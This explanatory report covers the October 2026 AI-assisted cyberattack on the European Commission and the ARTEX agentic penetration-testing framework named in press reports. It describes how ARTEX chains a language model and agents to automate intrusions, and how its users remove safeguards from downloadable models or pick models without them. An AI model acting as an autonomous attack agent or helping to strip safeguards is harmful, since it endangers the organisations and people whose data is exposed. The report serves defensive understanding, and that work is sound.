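# The AI-assisted cyberattack on the European Commission in October 2026

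## The Commission's computer systems and who protects them

In October 2026, attackers used a publicly available AI tool against the computer systems of the European Commission, the European Union's executive body. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October, took several applications offline and publicly confirmed it on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). On 23 November it warned users of EU Academy, its online learning website, that personal data had leaked, ABC News reported in *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026).

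The Commission proposes EU laws, runs EU policy from Brussels and manages the Union's budget. It has somewhat more than 30,000 staff, in departments mostly called directorates-general. Like any employer of that size, it holds a lot of information about its staff, including their addresses, salaries, spouses and sick leave. Much of this is stored in central systems that the Commission also runs for other EU bodies, so a problem with those systems can affect those bodies too.

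### Sysper, MyPMO and EU Academy

Sysper is the Commission's personnel system. The European Union Agency for Asylum's *Data Protection Notice HR management system (Sysper)* (2022) defines it as an "integrated information system for the management of human resources", used by the Commission and other EU institutions and agencies. The Commission's human resources department owns it and the digital services department provides it, according to the European Labour Authority's *Management of personal files of ELA staff (SYSPER)* (2025).

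Staff use Sysper to record their hours, request leave and telework, declare a marriage or a new child, and view their personnel file. Managers use it to approve leave and check timesheets, and personnel officers use it to track jobs, grades and promotions. *Use of SYSPER at FRA* (2019), a data protection record that the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights last updated in January 2026, lists these functions. When a change in someone's family or contract affects their pay, Sysper sends the data to a separate pay system.

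Sysper holds a correspondingly wide range of personal data. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights lists staff members' names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses, mobile numbers, emergency contacts, contracts, grades, salaries, payslips and bank accounts, as well as the names and birth dates of their partners and dependent children. Sysper also records the dates of sick leave, but staff should not store medical certificates or diagnoses in it. The Commission keeps data tied to continuing rights, such as pensions, for at least 120 years after the person's birth, so the system's security also matters to former staff and their families.

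Both agencies described their own use of Sysper, and agencies do not all use the same parts of it. For example, the European Union Agency for Asylum did not yet have the time-management modules in 2022. The list for Commission staff may differ, though it seems unlikely that the Commission, which owns the system, keeps less in it than a small agency does.

MyPMO is a phone and web app named after the Paymaster Office (PMO), the part of the Commission that pays salaries, pensions and medical claims. Current and former employees of all the EU institutions can use it, depending on their level of access, according to the European Commission's *MyPMO My Health* (2025), a user guide. To claim back a medical bill, they pick the family member who had the treatment, enter the date, type and cost of the treatment, attach a photograph of the invoice and send the claim to the office. The app also gives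 access to payslips and pension papers. The Paymaster Office's page on *MyPMO* also lists insurance cards, accident declarations and papers for work trips.

MyPMO and Sysper are connected. According to the European Commission's guide, when someone reports sick through MyPMO, the absence normally appears in their Sysper timesheet automatically, and their line manager receives it. A shutdown of either system can therefore disrupt work in the other.

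Medical claims involve the most sensitive data. MyPMO is the part of the Joint Sickness Insurance Scheme (JSIS), the health insurance of EU officials, that members see. The Commission's *JSIS privacy statement* lists identity and bank details, salary history, invoices, prescriptions and doctors' reports. The Commission keeps digitised claim files for ten years, and files on serious illness until ten years after the patient's death or, at most, 120 years after birth. The data listed are for the whole scheme, so an intruder who reached the app could not necessarily take all of them.

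EU Academy's users are mostly not Commission employees. The site offers the public courses and seminars on EU policies (Παναγιωτοπούλου, 2026, *Κυβερνοεπίθεση στην Κομισιόν*). *The EU Academy Privacy Statement* names a unit of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, as the "data controller", which decides why and how the site uses personal data. The site holds at least its users' names and email addresses. These are far less intimate than a medical file, but an assurance about staff data does not cover users outside the Commission.

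### Who does what in an incident

The Commission is the first responsible for protecting its own computer systems. In December 2023 the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted the *Regulation laying down measures for a high common level of cybersecurity*, which requires each EU institution, body and agency to assess its own risks, adopt a security plan and take protective measures, including backups, access controls and logins that require more than a password. The most senior administrative managers remain responsible for this work even if they delegate it. The Regulation doesn't cover classified systems, which follow stricter rules.

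In practice, the Commission's IT department, the Directorate-General for Digital Services, does much of the work of protecting these systems. It stores Sysper's data at the Commission's computing centre in Luxembourg, according to the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights. When something goes wrong, it is the Commission that can switch an application off and has to explain the shutdown to the people who depend on it.

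CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, bodies and agencies, has more than 60 staff for more than 90 client bodies, according to its *About us* page. With so few staff, it can hardly run their daily security. It advises them, watches for threats, helps to investigate intrusions and passes warnings from one body to the next. The Commission must send it an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. CERT-EU also coordinates the response to a "major incident", which the Regulation defines as one that overwhelms both the affected body and CERT-EU, or that has a significant impact on at least two bodies. If CERT-EU suspects a crime, it advises on how to report it to the police.

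CERT-EU is in an odd position when the Commission is attacked, because it belongs administratively to the Directorate-General for Digital Services, the department that runs the Commission's computers, and the Commission appoints its head. To create some distance, the Regulation gives CERT-EU the status of an autonomous provider for all EU bodies and lets the Commission appoint the head only with the approval of two thirds of the Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board.

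That Board oversees the arrangement. It has eighteen members, one from each of fifteen bodies, including the Parliament, the Commission and the European Central Bank, and three who represent the smaller agencies. It sets CERT-EU's direction and monitors whether each body follows the rules. If one does not, the Board can issue an opinion, then a warning, then a call for an audit. As a last resort, it can recommend that others temporarily stop sending data to that body. The body under scrutiny cannot vote on these measures. The Regulation gives the Board no power to impose fines and requires only three meetings a year, so the Board is not suited to fighting an attack as it unfolds. The *Annual Report 2025* of the Board (IICB) describes slower work, such as evaluating the resilience of the EU bodies' technology suppliers.

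The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the independent authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. It becomes involved when an attack leads to a personal data breach, a security failure in which personal data is lost, altered, disclosed or accessed without authority. Not every attack does, since intruders may enter a network and leave without touching anyone's records. When a breach does occur, CERT-EU supports the affected body in cooperation with the EDPS, which keeps its separate supervisory powers. Staff and other affected people can also complain directly to the EDPS.

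### How a testing tool becomes an attack tool

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner did not intend, such as show a record without asking for a password. The program's maker can usually fix the mistake with an update, but every copy without the update stays exposed. A misconfiguration, in which somebody has chosen unsafe settings, can do the same damage even if the program has no mistakes.

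Organisations look for such weaknesses through penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find them before criminals do. The tester and the owner first agree on the limits of the test. The tester then looks for a way in and reports it so that the owner can close it. CERT-EU has a team that does this for the organisations it serves. Under the 2023 law, a security audit may include penetration testing by a trusted private firm.

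Until recently this was slow work for specialists, but large language models have changed that. A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text a user supplies. Computer code and commands are also text, so the model can write them, and it can read an error message and suggest what to try next. By itself, it only produces text and cannot act on another computer.

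An agentic framework is software that lets a language model plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal set by a person. The framework prompts the model for a first step, carries it out with ordinary software tools, and returns the result to the model. The model then proposes the next step, and this continues until it reaches the goal or stops without reaching it. Programmers use the same arrangement every day in coding agents, which run commands and work with development tools. CERT-EU notes on its home page that these agents rely on a language model and a growing set of additions around it. ARTEX, the open-source tool that press reports name in connection with the Commission, is an agentic framework for penetration testing.

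Until they find a weakness, testers and criminals do much the same things, except that testers have the owner's permission. Software can't reliably verify that permission. A company that sells a testing service can at least ask customers to prove that they own the system. Open-source software lacks this check because anyone can download it, and anyone with some skill can remove a restriction from the code. If a framework depends on a commercial language model, the company that runs the model may still notice misuse and refuse the requests.

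There are still good reasons to publish such tools. Defenders with small budgets can use them to find their own weaknesses, and outsiders can inspect how they work. The EU's legislators took a similar view in 2023, writing in the preamble to the Regulation that open-source security tools can contribute to openness. They were discussing open source in general, well before anyone released ARTEX.

### Three grades of evidence

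The Commission has confirmed some claims about the October attack on the record. Reporters attribute others to unnamed officials, and some questions have no public answer. A single news article often mixes these, sometimes within a sentence.

"Indeed we can confirm that this was done with AI tools," Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). Regnier declined to identify the tool, but an EU official told the news outlet Politico that CERT-EU had identified it as ARTEX. CERT-EU has publicly warned that several attackers around the world use ARTEX. The summary of that warning on its home page names no victim, so it makes the official's account more plausible but does not confirm it.

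A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, that the Commission had taken several services offline as a protective measure. Politico reported that Sysper and MyPMO were among the systems affected, according to Lyon (2026), in *LIVE*, for the news site Protos. Regnier said on the record that the attack "resulted in leak of personal data of EU Academy users", according to The News International's *EU Commission shuts down EU Academy after cyberattack data leak* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*, specified that the data included names and email addresses, a detail Παναγιωτοπούλου attributed to an official who spoke anonymously.

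An on-record statement deserves more weight because a named person made it for the institution and must answer for it later. It is still the victim's own account, and its wording matters. According to Xinhua, Regnier said that investigators had found no evidence of "a data breach affecting Commission staff as a whole", which does not rule out a breach affecting some of them. Unnamed officials may know more and speak more freely, but readers cannot judge their motives or how close they were to the events. Martin and The Brussels Times both took the name ARTEX from Politico, so their articles are not independent evidence for it.

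The last grade covers who carried out the attack, why, and how much they accessed. On 19 November Regnier would not assess the scale of the attack or confirm that it had ended. The Commission or CERT-EU may know some of these answers, while others may be unknown even to the investigators, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

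## January to September 2026: two earlier breaches and a plan for AI-enabled attacks

Before the October attack, the Commission had disclosed two other breaches in 2026. In January attackers got into the system that manages its staff's mobile phones, and in March they copied a large amount of data from one of its Amazon cloud accounts. In the following months, EU bodies warned that AI would make attacks faster and cheaper, and in July the Commission published a plan in response.

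### The staff phone system in January

On 30 January the Commission found traces of an attack on the central system it uses to manage staff phones. Such systems can install apps, enforce security settings and erase lost phones, so an intruder who controls one may be able to reach many phones at once. The attackers may have accessed the names and mobile numbers of some staff, according to the European Commission's *Commission responds to cyber attack on its central mobile infrastructure* (2026). The Commission contained the incident and cleaned the system within nine hours, and found no sign that the attackers had broken into the phones themselves.

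It issued that statement on the evening of Friday 6 February, a week after finding the traces, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Discloses January Cyberattack That Exposed Some Staff Data* (2026). At 20:50 that evening, the IT helpdesk sent staff an email, the European Commission's *Mobile device vulnerability* (2026). It asked them to report anything unusual on their phones, such as a message from a fake support account for Signal, an encrypted messaging app, asking for a verification code. If this was the first warning, staff had gone a week without knowing that strangers might have their phone numbers.

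The Commission did not name the software involved or say how the attackers got in. Suspicion fell on Endpoint Manager Mobile, a phone management product from the American company Ivanti. The Stack's *European Commission's mobile management infrastructure hacked* (2026) pointed out that the Commission had found the breach one day after Ivanti published an advisory on two critical vulnerabilities in that product. *Rapid detection following intrusion into the European Commission's mobile infrastructure* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, said the attackers may have used those flaws. Computing's *European Commission breached* raised a possible link to attacks on Dutch institutions the week before.

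The timing makes Ivanti a reasonable guess, since attackers often hurry to use a newly announced flaw before customers install the update. However, neither the statement nor the email to staff mentions Ivanti.

### The Amazon cloud account in March

Much more is public about the March breach, because CERT-EU published a detailed account of it with the Commission's agreement. Hartman (2026), who was tracking the wider hacking campaign, dated the account's publication to 2–3 April.

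The breach affected the service that hosts public europa.eu websites for the Commission and many other EU bodies, on computers rented from Amazon Web Services. According to CERT-EU's *European Commission cloud breach* (2026), it began on 19 March with Trivy, an open-source tool for checking software for vulnerabilities. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and the Commission received the altered version through its normal software updates. That version gave the attackers a secret key to the Commission's Amazon account, which they used to copy data. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because the intruders reach their victim through a supplier it trusts.

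The Commission's security operations centre received its first alerts on 24 March, five days after the attackers obtained the key. It informed CERT-EU the next day and disabled the stolen key. CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved on to the Commission's other Amazon accounts, although the key could have allowed it.

On 27 March, three days after detection, the Commission issued a press release. The Dutch version, *Commissie reageert op cyberaanval op haar Europa-webplatform* (2026), said that early findings suggested data had been stolen from the websites and that the attack had not affected the Commission's internal systems. Commission spokesperson Regnier confirmed the attack the same day, according to Bloomberg's *European Commission's Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026).

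A day later ShinyHunters, a group that extorts money by threatening to publish stolen data, posted the files on the dark web. It claimed to have 350 gigabytes, according to Agence Europe's *New cyber attack targeting europa.eu platform* (2026). CERT-EU measured 340 gigabytes, or 91.7 when compressed.

ShinyHunters' claim that the stolen data included copies of mail servers, confidential documents and contracts was harder to confirm. By early April CERT-EU had confirmed that it contained names, usernames and email addresses, along with at least 51,992 files related to outgoing emails. Most of these emails were automatic notifications with little content, but some may have included text that members of the public had sent in. The data related to websites of up to 71 clients of the hosting service, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. CERT-EU was still analysing the databases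 when it published these figures.

Agence Europe reported that Regnier said on 30 March that the attackers had taken only data "already in the public domain". This is hard to reconcile with the account CERT-EU published a few days later. Regnier may have relied on an incomplete analysis, but the Commission had said on 27 March that it was still investigating the full impact. *Warning* (2026), published on 1 April by the security team of Masaryk University in Czechia, gave more cautious advice, telling people with europa.eu accounts to change their passwords and watch for fraudulent messages.

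CERT-EU and the Commission concluded with high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy. The dates matched, the attackers went after the kind of cloud keys that the tampered tool was stealing elsewhere, and the Commission was running the tampered version at the time. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, blamed the tampering on a group known as TeamPCP. CERT-EU did not explain how the data reached ShinyHunters. The two groups may have worked together, or one may have sold the data to the other.

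### Seven days, three days and the question of a link

The Commission took seven days to publicly disclose the January breach and three days to disclose the March breach. It took 28 days to confirm the October attack, which Arghire (2026) reported on 20 November in *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services*.

Two cases allow only a rough comparison, and the Commission had special reasons to announce the March breach quickly, because it had to inform dozens of other EU bodies that were involved and the thieves could have revealed the breach at any moment. January is perhaps the fairer comparison, since that attack hit an internal system and possibly exposed staff data. The Commission contained that attack in nine hours and took a week to announce it. It announced both breaches before it had finished investigating them, so an unfinished investigation had not previously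 kept it silent for a month.

Officials have not publicly linked the January, March and October incidents. The Commission named no culprit for January. Neither its public statements on the two earlier attacks nor CERT-EU's account of the March breach mentioned AI. The known methods also give little reason to connect the three incidents. The same attacker could still be responsible for all of them, but the shared victim is weak evidence of that because many groups target the EU institutions.

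### What EU bodies expected of AI

On 21 April, six months before the October attack, CERT-EU published *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* (2026). Many flaws had stayed hidden for years because looking for them cost too much. According to the paper, AI makes searching cheap enough to succeed even with a low hit rate. An AI agent that fails most of the time can still find more flaws than a human expert because it can try thousands of approaches an hour.

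Repairs have not sped up as much. Organisations typically take 30 to 60 days to install updates, since a hasty update can break the systems they depend on. CERT-EU cited Google's estimates of the average time between the release of a fix and the first attacks using the flaw. This fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven in the 2026 edition of Google's report, meaning attacks began on average a week before the fix was released.

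The paper also described how quickly the models were improving. In one test on the Firefox browser, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), while its predecessor produced two. On a benchmark of critical real-world vulnerabilities, the best success rate rose from 13% to 90% in less than a year. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but CERT-EU expected similar abilities to spread through models that anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards from such models by training them further.

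CERT-EU, the service that protects the Commission, had also built an AI system for penetration testing, the same general kind of tool as ARTEX. Several AI agents, each specialising in one type of vulnerability, examined an application and shared their findings. The system could then test whether a flaw was exploitable and write a fix. CERT-EU reported that the system consistently found real vulnerabilities in serious applications, but did not publish how many. It warned that, because the system used publicly available models, hostile states and criminal groups could build something similar, if they had not already done so.

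CERT-EU saw some grounds for optimism, since every flaw that defenders find and fix first is one fewer for attackers to exploit. In the short term, though, defenders have more work to do, because they must check each finding, repair the flaw and test the repair, while an attacker needs only one method that works. CERT-EU's eight recommendations were mostly established good practice, such as exposing fewer services to the internet, limiting each user's access and fixing critical flaws in exposed systems within days. It also urged organisations to test their own systems with AI and to prepare for faster attacks.

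Two months later, on 22 June, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) gave similar advice in a statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). No EU body signed it. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote of AI's effect on attack and defence. They told leaders to assume that breaches would occur and to practise containing them. They also acknowledged that their practical advice, such as updating systems more quickly and isolating old ones, was not new.

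In July the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which mainly supports member states and companies, said it expected software makers to release fixes more often and warned that this could cause more interruptions to services. It recommended moving resources from finding flaws to deciding which ones to fix first (ENISA, 2026).

Serious incidents were becoming more frequent. EU bodies registered eight "significant incidents" in the first half of 2026, according to Euronews' *State actors tried to hack EU officials' messaging apps, cybersecurity body warns* (2026). CERT-EU had responded to nine in all of 2025, seven of which involved software vulnerabilities, according to its *Threat Landscape Report 2025*.

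The 2026 figure comes from a confidential presentation by the Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board, and only press accounts of it are public. EU officials showed the presentation to national governments in July, and Politico obtained it, according to The Next Web's *EU officials were targeted on WhatsApp, an internal document shows* (2026). The count covers all EU bodies, and the press accounts do not specify how many of the eight involved AI. The presentation mentioned the March cloud breach and described attempts by state-backed hackers to take over senior officials' Signal and WhatsApp accounts. The Commission's helpdesk had warned staff about this kind of trick in February.

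### The action plan of 7 July

On 7 July the Commission presented its response, the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, the Commission warned that the most advanced AI abilities would become increasingly accessible to criminals, and cited CERT-EU's April paper. The plan is a policy document and creates no legal duties by itself. It lists nine key actions, most of them planned for the last quarter of 2026.

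| Key action | Who leads it | Date in the plan | Possible by 22 October? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A European capacity to evaluate AI models, including for cybersecurity risks | Commission | 2027 | No |
| 2. A blueprint for giving European organisations access to advanced AI for cybersecurity | Commission with ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 | Only if early in the quarter |
| 3. A secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity work | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | Last quarter of 2026 | Only if early in the quarter |
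| 4. Guidance on protection against AI-powered threats and on the safe use of AI in defence | ENISA with other EU bodies | From the third quarter of 2026 | Yes |
| 5. Better practices and tools for handling vulnerabilities | Commission, member states, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 | Yes, at least in part |
| 6. A pilot campaign to secure critical open-source software | ENISA with partners | Last quarter of 2026 | Only if early in the quarter |
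| 7. A competition to develop AI that helps to fix vulnerabilities | Commission with the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre | Last quarter of 2026 | Only if early in the quarter |
| 8. Access to the EU's AI computing centres for cybersecurity work | Commission with member states | None | Unclear |
| 9. Training in AI for cybersecurity professionals | Commission with member states and industry | Last quarter of 2026 | Only if early in the quarter |

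Only the guidance and the work on vulnerabilities were due to start before October. Both are ongoing tasks with no end date, and guidance protects a system only once somebody acts on it. The Commission's technicians did not need to wait for the new guidance, because they could already use CERT-EU's April paper, which the plan cites as an example of such advice.

The five actions planned for the last quarter could have started at most three weeks before the Commission detected the attack, and would probably have helped little by then. The access blueprint, for example, would set criteria for deciding which European organisations should get access to restricted AI models, but AI companies would not have to follow them. The competition is meant to produce new defensive software, which takes more than a few weeks to develop.

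Two legal measures did take effect before the October attack. On 2 August the Commission gained powers under the AI Act to check how providers of the most advanced models limit the risk of misuse for hacking. It can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or ask them to withdraw a model. On 11 September new reporting duties began under the Cyber Resilience Act, according to the European Commission's *New EU plan to address the risks and opportunities of advanced AI* (2026). That law covers products with digital elements, and most of its security requirements will apply only from December 2027. Both measures may make software and AI models safer over time, but they regulate suppliers and did not require the Commission to change its own systems.

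The European Commission wrote little in the plan about protecting the EU institutions themselves. It said they "can lead by example" in basic security and in using AI to find vulnerabilities, with support from CERT-EU and the Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board. It set no deadline for this, and none of the nine key actions deals specifically with the institutions' defences.

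## July to November 2026: ARTEX, the tool named in press reports

The Commission has not named the tool that attackers used against it in October. Press reports that it was ARTEX trace back to Politico, which cited an unnamed EU official. If the official was right, the attackers used software that had been free for anyone to download since the summer.

Much is publicly known about ARTEX because security companies and the FBI have examined its use against other victims. Their findings give some idea of what the Commission may have faced, but they cannot show what happened in Brussels.

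### Release, disavowal and removal

A developer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub. Sources disagree on the month. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, dates the release to July, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* specifies late July. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) dates it to August.

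ARTEX was more likely released in late July than in August. The FBI estimated that the project gathered 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, within ten weeks. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, ten weeks after 30 July. The August date may come from the first attacks, since the FBI traced malicious use back to "at least August".

The Wall Street Journal identified the developer, Autumn-27, as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, according to Greig. The developer had earlier written ScopeSentry, a program widely used in China that lists an organisation's computers and websites and checks them for weaknesses. TechRadar reported that Censys, a company that scans the internet, described ARTEX as a layer of AI agents on top of that earlier work. This background fits the developer's claim to have built ARTEX for authorised testing.

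On 7 October CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that attackers had used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions. The attackers had left some of their own files open to the internet in mid-August, so they were probably using the tool within about three weeks of its release.

The developer, Autumn-27, responded on GitHub the day after CrowdStrike's report. In the statement, quoted in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026), Autumn-27 denied any association with the attacks and wrote that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer would no longer share ARTEX's code or update the tool. Autumn-27 removed the code from GitHub the same day.

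By then it was too late to withdraw the tool, because anyone who has downloaded open-source code can keep, change and republish it. An English translation appeared on the day of the removal, and by 24 November users had copied it more than 6,900 times and given it nearly 18,500 stars, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). That is at least nine times as many stars as the original received in its first ten weeks, by the FBI's estimate. Cox spoke to several people who were giving copies to anyone who wanted one.

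Publicity probably helped the translation spread. On 20 November, a week after the FBI's alert and a day after the Commission confirmed the attack, people made a new copy about every two minutes. Many of them may have been curious programmers, or defenders who wanted to study it.

The FBI also mentioned a commercial version. It is unclear whether the original developer is involved in it, because The Hacker News lists a version with almost the same name among the renamed copies other people have made.

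When the Commission detected the attack on 22 October, the original code had been offline for two weeks. If the attackers did use ARTEX, they may have downloaded it before the removal or used one of the copies.

### What the tool does

ARTEX works like other agentic frameworks. A person sets a goal in ordinary language, a large language model from an outside provider chooses the steps, and software agents carry them out. The agents specialise in different tasks, such as surveying the target or copying data. According to the FBI, the person has little to do after setting the goal.

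In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hostile hackers, compared the model to a car's engine and the framework to its body, chassis and wheels. The comparison is apt because an attacker can switch to a different model and keep the framework if a provider blocks them or a better model comes out.

The FBI listed six families of models that work with ARTEX. Three are American (Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, and Grok) and three are Chinese (DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi). The list does not show how often attackers use each model. In copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled, investigators mostly found Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributed their popularity to their ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards. TechRadar reported that the attackers in the South Korean case relied mainly on a DeepSeek model and also ran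 Grok and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The intrusion methods are old. "They haven't come up with new types of vulnerabilities," Meyers told ABC News, and he added that defenders therefore know how to protect against them. Guillaume Valadon of GitGuardian said the main change was speed. Both work for companies that sell protection against hackers and might be expected to stress how new the threat is, so their agreement is more convincing.

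Speed and low cost still matter a great deal, because the slow work of looking for a way in used to limit how many targets a small group could attack. ARTEX takes over much of that work. CERT-EU warned in April that AI was making it cheap to search for vulnerabilities. The FBI warned that small groups could now run several campaigns at once, and that people with little technical skill could carry out complex attacks.

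Some ARTEX users have been careless. TechRadar reported that Censys had found 32 folders open to the public on computers running the tool, and that one operator had exposed an entire personal directory. This is consistent with the FBI's view that ARTEX attracts people with limited skills, although experts also make such mistakes.

ARTEX generates a lot of suspicious traffic that can set off alarms, but an alarm may be of little use if no technician reads it until the next morning. According to the FBI, attackers may reach their goal before anyone can organise a response.

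The FBI also observed that the tool was good at finding systems on the edge of an organisation, such as supplier portals, older services and employee applications, which often get less attention than the main services. Sysper and MyPMO are employee applications, but that does not mean the attackers entered the Commission through them. The Commission could have switched them off as a precaution, or because they depended on something else that the attackers had reached.

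### The FBI alert and other reported victims

The FBI published its alert on Friday 13 November, six days before the Commission publicly confirmed that it had been attacked. The FBI wrote that various attackers had used ARTEX against organisations around the world since at least August. It listed ten sectors: financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. It singled out two campaigns but did not name the Commission as a victim of either.

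One was the series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people. TechRadar, citing CrowdStrike's investigation, reported that they broke into a loan enquiry service for brokers at one bank and a mobile system for employees at another, and took sensitive data from both. CrowdStrike did not identify the attackers, but believed that they were Chinese, wanted money and were not working for a state. It discovered the operation partly through files they had left open, which included their instructions to the AI. Some file names suggested that they were also interested in payment and gaming companies.

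The other campaign targeted customers of a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing other organisations' computers. Like the Commission's breach in March, it was a supply-chain attack. Microsoft linked the campaign to Storm-0940, its name for a hacking group connected to China. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the hackers targeted hundreds of organisations and gained administrator-level access in some of them. TechRadar, citing Microsoft's findings, reported that they were making 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute at one point.

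The extent of the damage is less certain than the FBI's alert first suggested. On 13 November the FBI wrote that the ConnectWise attack had "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants (customers' separate areas within a cloud service). *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) repeated this four days later. But *FBI warning* (Hays Post, 2026) reprinted the FBI's text on 19 November with "attempted sign-ins to" in the same sentence. The FBI had apparently corrected its wording. Most attempted sign-ins in such a campaign presumably fail, so the difference is large. The later wording also fits better with Arghire's report that the hackers got privileged access in only some places.

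The most widely repeated figure in the FBI's alert is that some intrusions had gone "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours". The FBI cited the same source for this figure as for the ConnectWise case, and TechRadar also attributed it to Microsoft's findings about that campaign. The figure therefore seems to describe the faster intrusions in that one campaign, and it does not describe the attack on the Commission.

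The figure covers only the time until the intruders obtain privileged access, after which they may still have to find the data they want and copy it. Cox went a little too far in writing that, according to the FBI, ARTEX can complete an entire hack in a few hours. That may well be true in some cases, but the claim in the FBI's summary is narrower.

Greig wrote that ARTEX had also been implicated in attacks on financial institutions in Japan, and that the Japanese and South Korean attacks had caused national scandals. He did not give the number of victims in Japan or say who was responsible there. The Japanese reports are therefore weaker evidence about how attackers use the tool than CrowdStrike's account of the South Korean case.

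Amazon published its own findings on the day of the FBI's alert. It had seen several separate groups with links to China using ARTEX, Greig reported. In one campaign, attackers stole the digital keys that paying customers use to access AI models. They then used those keys to run their own models and search for more keys, at the victims' expense. In another, attackers targeted cryptocurrency exchanges, using live deepfakes (AI-generated video of a person) to get past identity checks.

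These cases involve both thieves seeking money and a group that Microsoft links to a state. Even if CERT-EU was right about ARTEX, the choice of tool is weak evidence of who attacked the Commission. The tool is Chinese, and several of its known users appear to be Chinese too, but by October anyone could get it.

In mid-November some people also suspected that ARTEX was connected to a series of failures affecting Microsoft's email service, American air traffic and several large banks. The FBI's Dallas office had posted the alert on X as the failures were happening. The post had drawn more than five million views by 17 November, according to Stanton. An FBI official saw no apparent connection between ARTEX and the failures, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026).

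People were also starting to use the name loosely. ABC News reported that by early December "ARTEX" had become a byword for AI hacking tools in general. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described it as one example of a broader shift. The name therefore calls for some care in secondhand reports. This is less of a concern in the Commission's case, because the EU official attributed the identification to CERT-EU, whose specialists can tell one framework from another.

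### Counting the control panels

Operators control ARTEX through a web page, which security researchers call a console. Many leave the console open to the internet, though they don't have to. Companies that scan the internet can then recognise and count these consoles without knowing who runs them.

Lake (2026) published Censys's count in *ARTEX* on 5 November. Eight days later, the FBI gave a slightly higher number, which Greig also traced to Censys, so the FBI may have used an updated count. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that tracks internet threats, counted ARTEX together with fourteen similar frameworks in *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026). The largest number comes from the security company Intezer, whose researchers searched almost six months of stored scans for a feature that the original panel shares with its translations and renamed copies.

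| Source of the count | What it covers | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys, in Lake | Computers with a visible ARTEX panel | Published 5 November | 1,465 |
| Researchers cited by the FBI | Visible ARTEX panels | Early November | Over 1,600 |
| Shadowserver | Visible installations of 15 AI attack frameworks | 23 November | About 4,200; ARTEX made up around 70% on most days |
| Intezer, in The Hacker News | All internet addresses at which an ARTEX panel appeared | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the code's removal |

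The totals differ partly because the sources counted different things. Censys and Shadowserver counted the panels visible at about the time of their scans. Intezer counted every address it saw over the whole period, including those that had long since disappeared. Half of the panels in its data stayed reachable for no more than about eight days, so a running total soon far exceeds the number online at any one time. Intezer saw about 4,200 panels in the last week of the period.

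There was real growth as well. Intezer found fewer than ten new panels a week in August, but between 900 and 1,300 a week after the developer removed the code. The Hacker News presented this as the opposite of what the removal was meant to do. The removal clearly did not stop the spread, but it is much less clear that the removal caused it. Before the removal, 831 panels had already appeared, nearly all of them in September and early October, so the number was already climbing fast. CrowdStrike's report, the press coverage and the English translation would probably have attracted new users anyway.

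Many of the panels belong to researchers and to professional testers working with permission, so none of these figures is a count of attackers. TechRadar's article opened by calling all of the roughly 1,500 installations malicious, but later reported Censys's warning that some were not. Censys found that 155 of the 1,465 computers it identified, about a tenth, also ran at least one other tool common in cyberattacks. This is a reason for suspicion, although professional testers use some of the same tools.

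One operator can also account for many panels. About 650 of the computers that Censys found belonged to two groups with identical settings, which left roughly 815 distinct installations. Intezer counted internet addresses, so it counted a panel twice if the operator moved it to a new server. But careful attackers would hide their panels, and neither Censys nor Intezer could have counted those, so the FBI thought the true number of installations was probably much higher.

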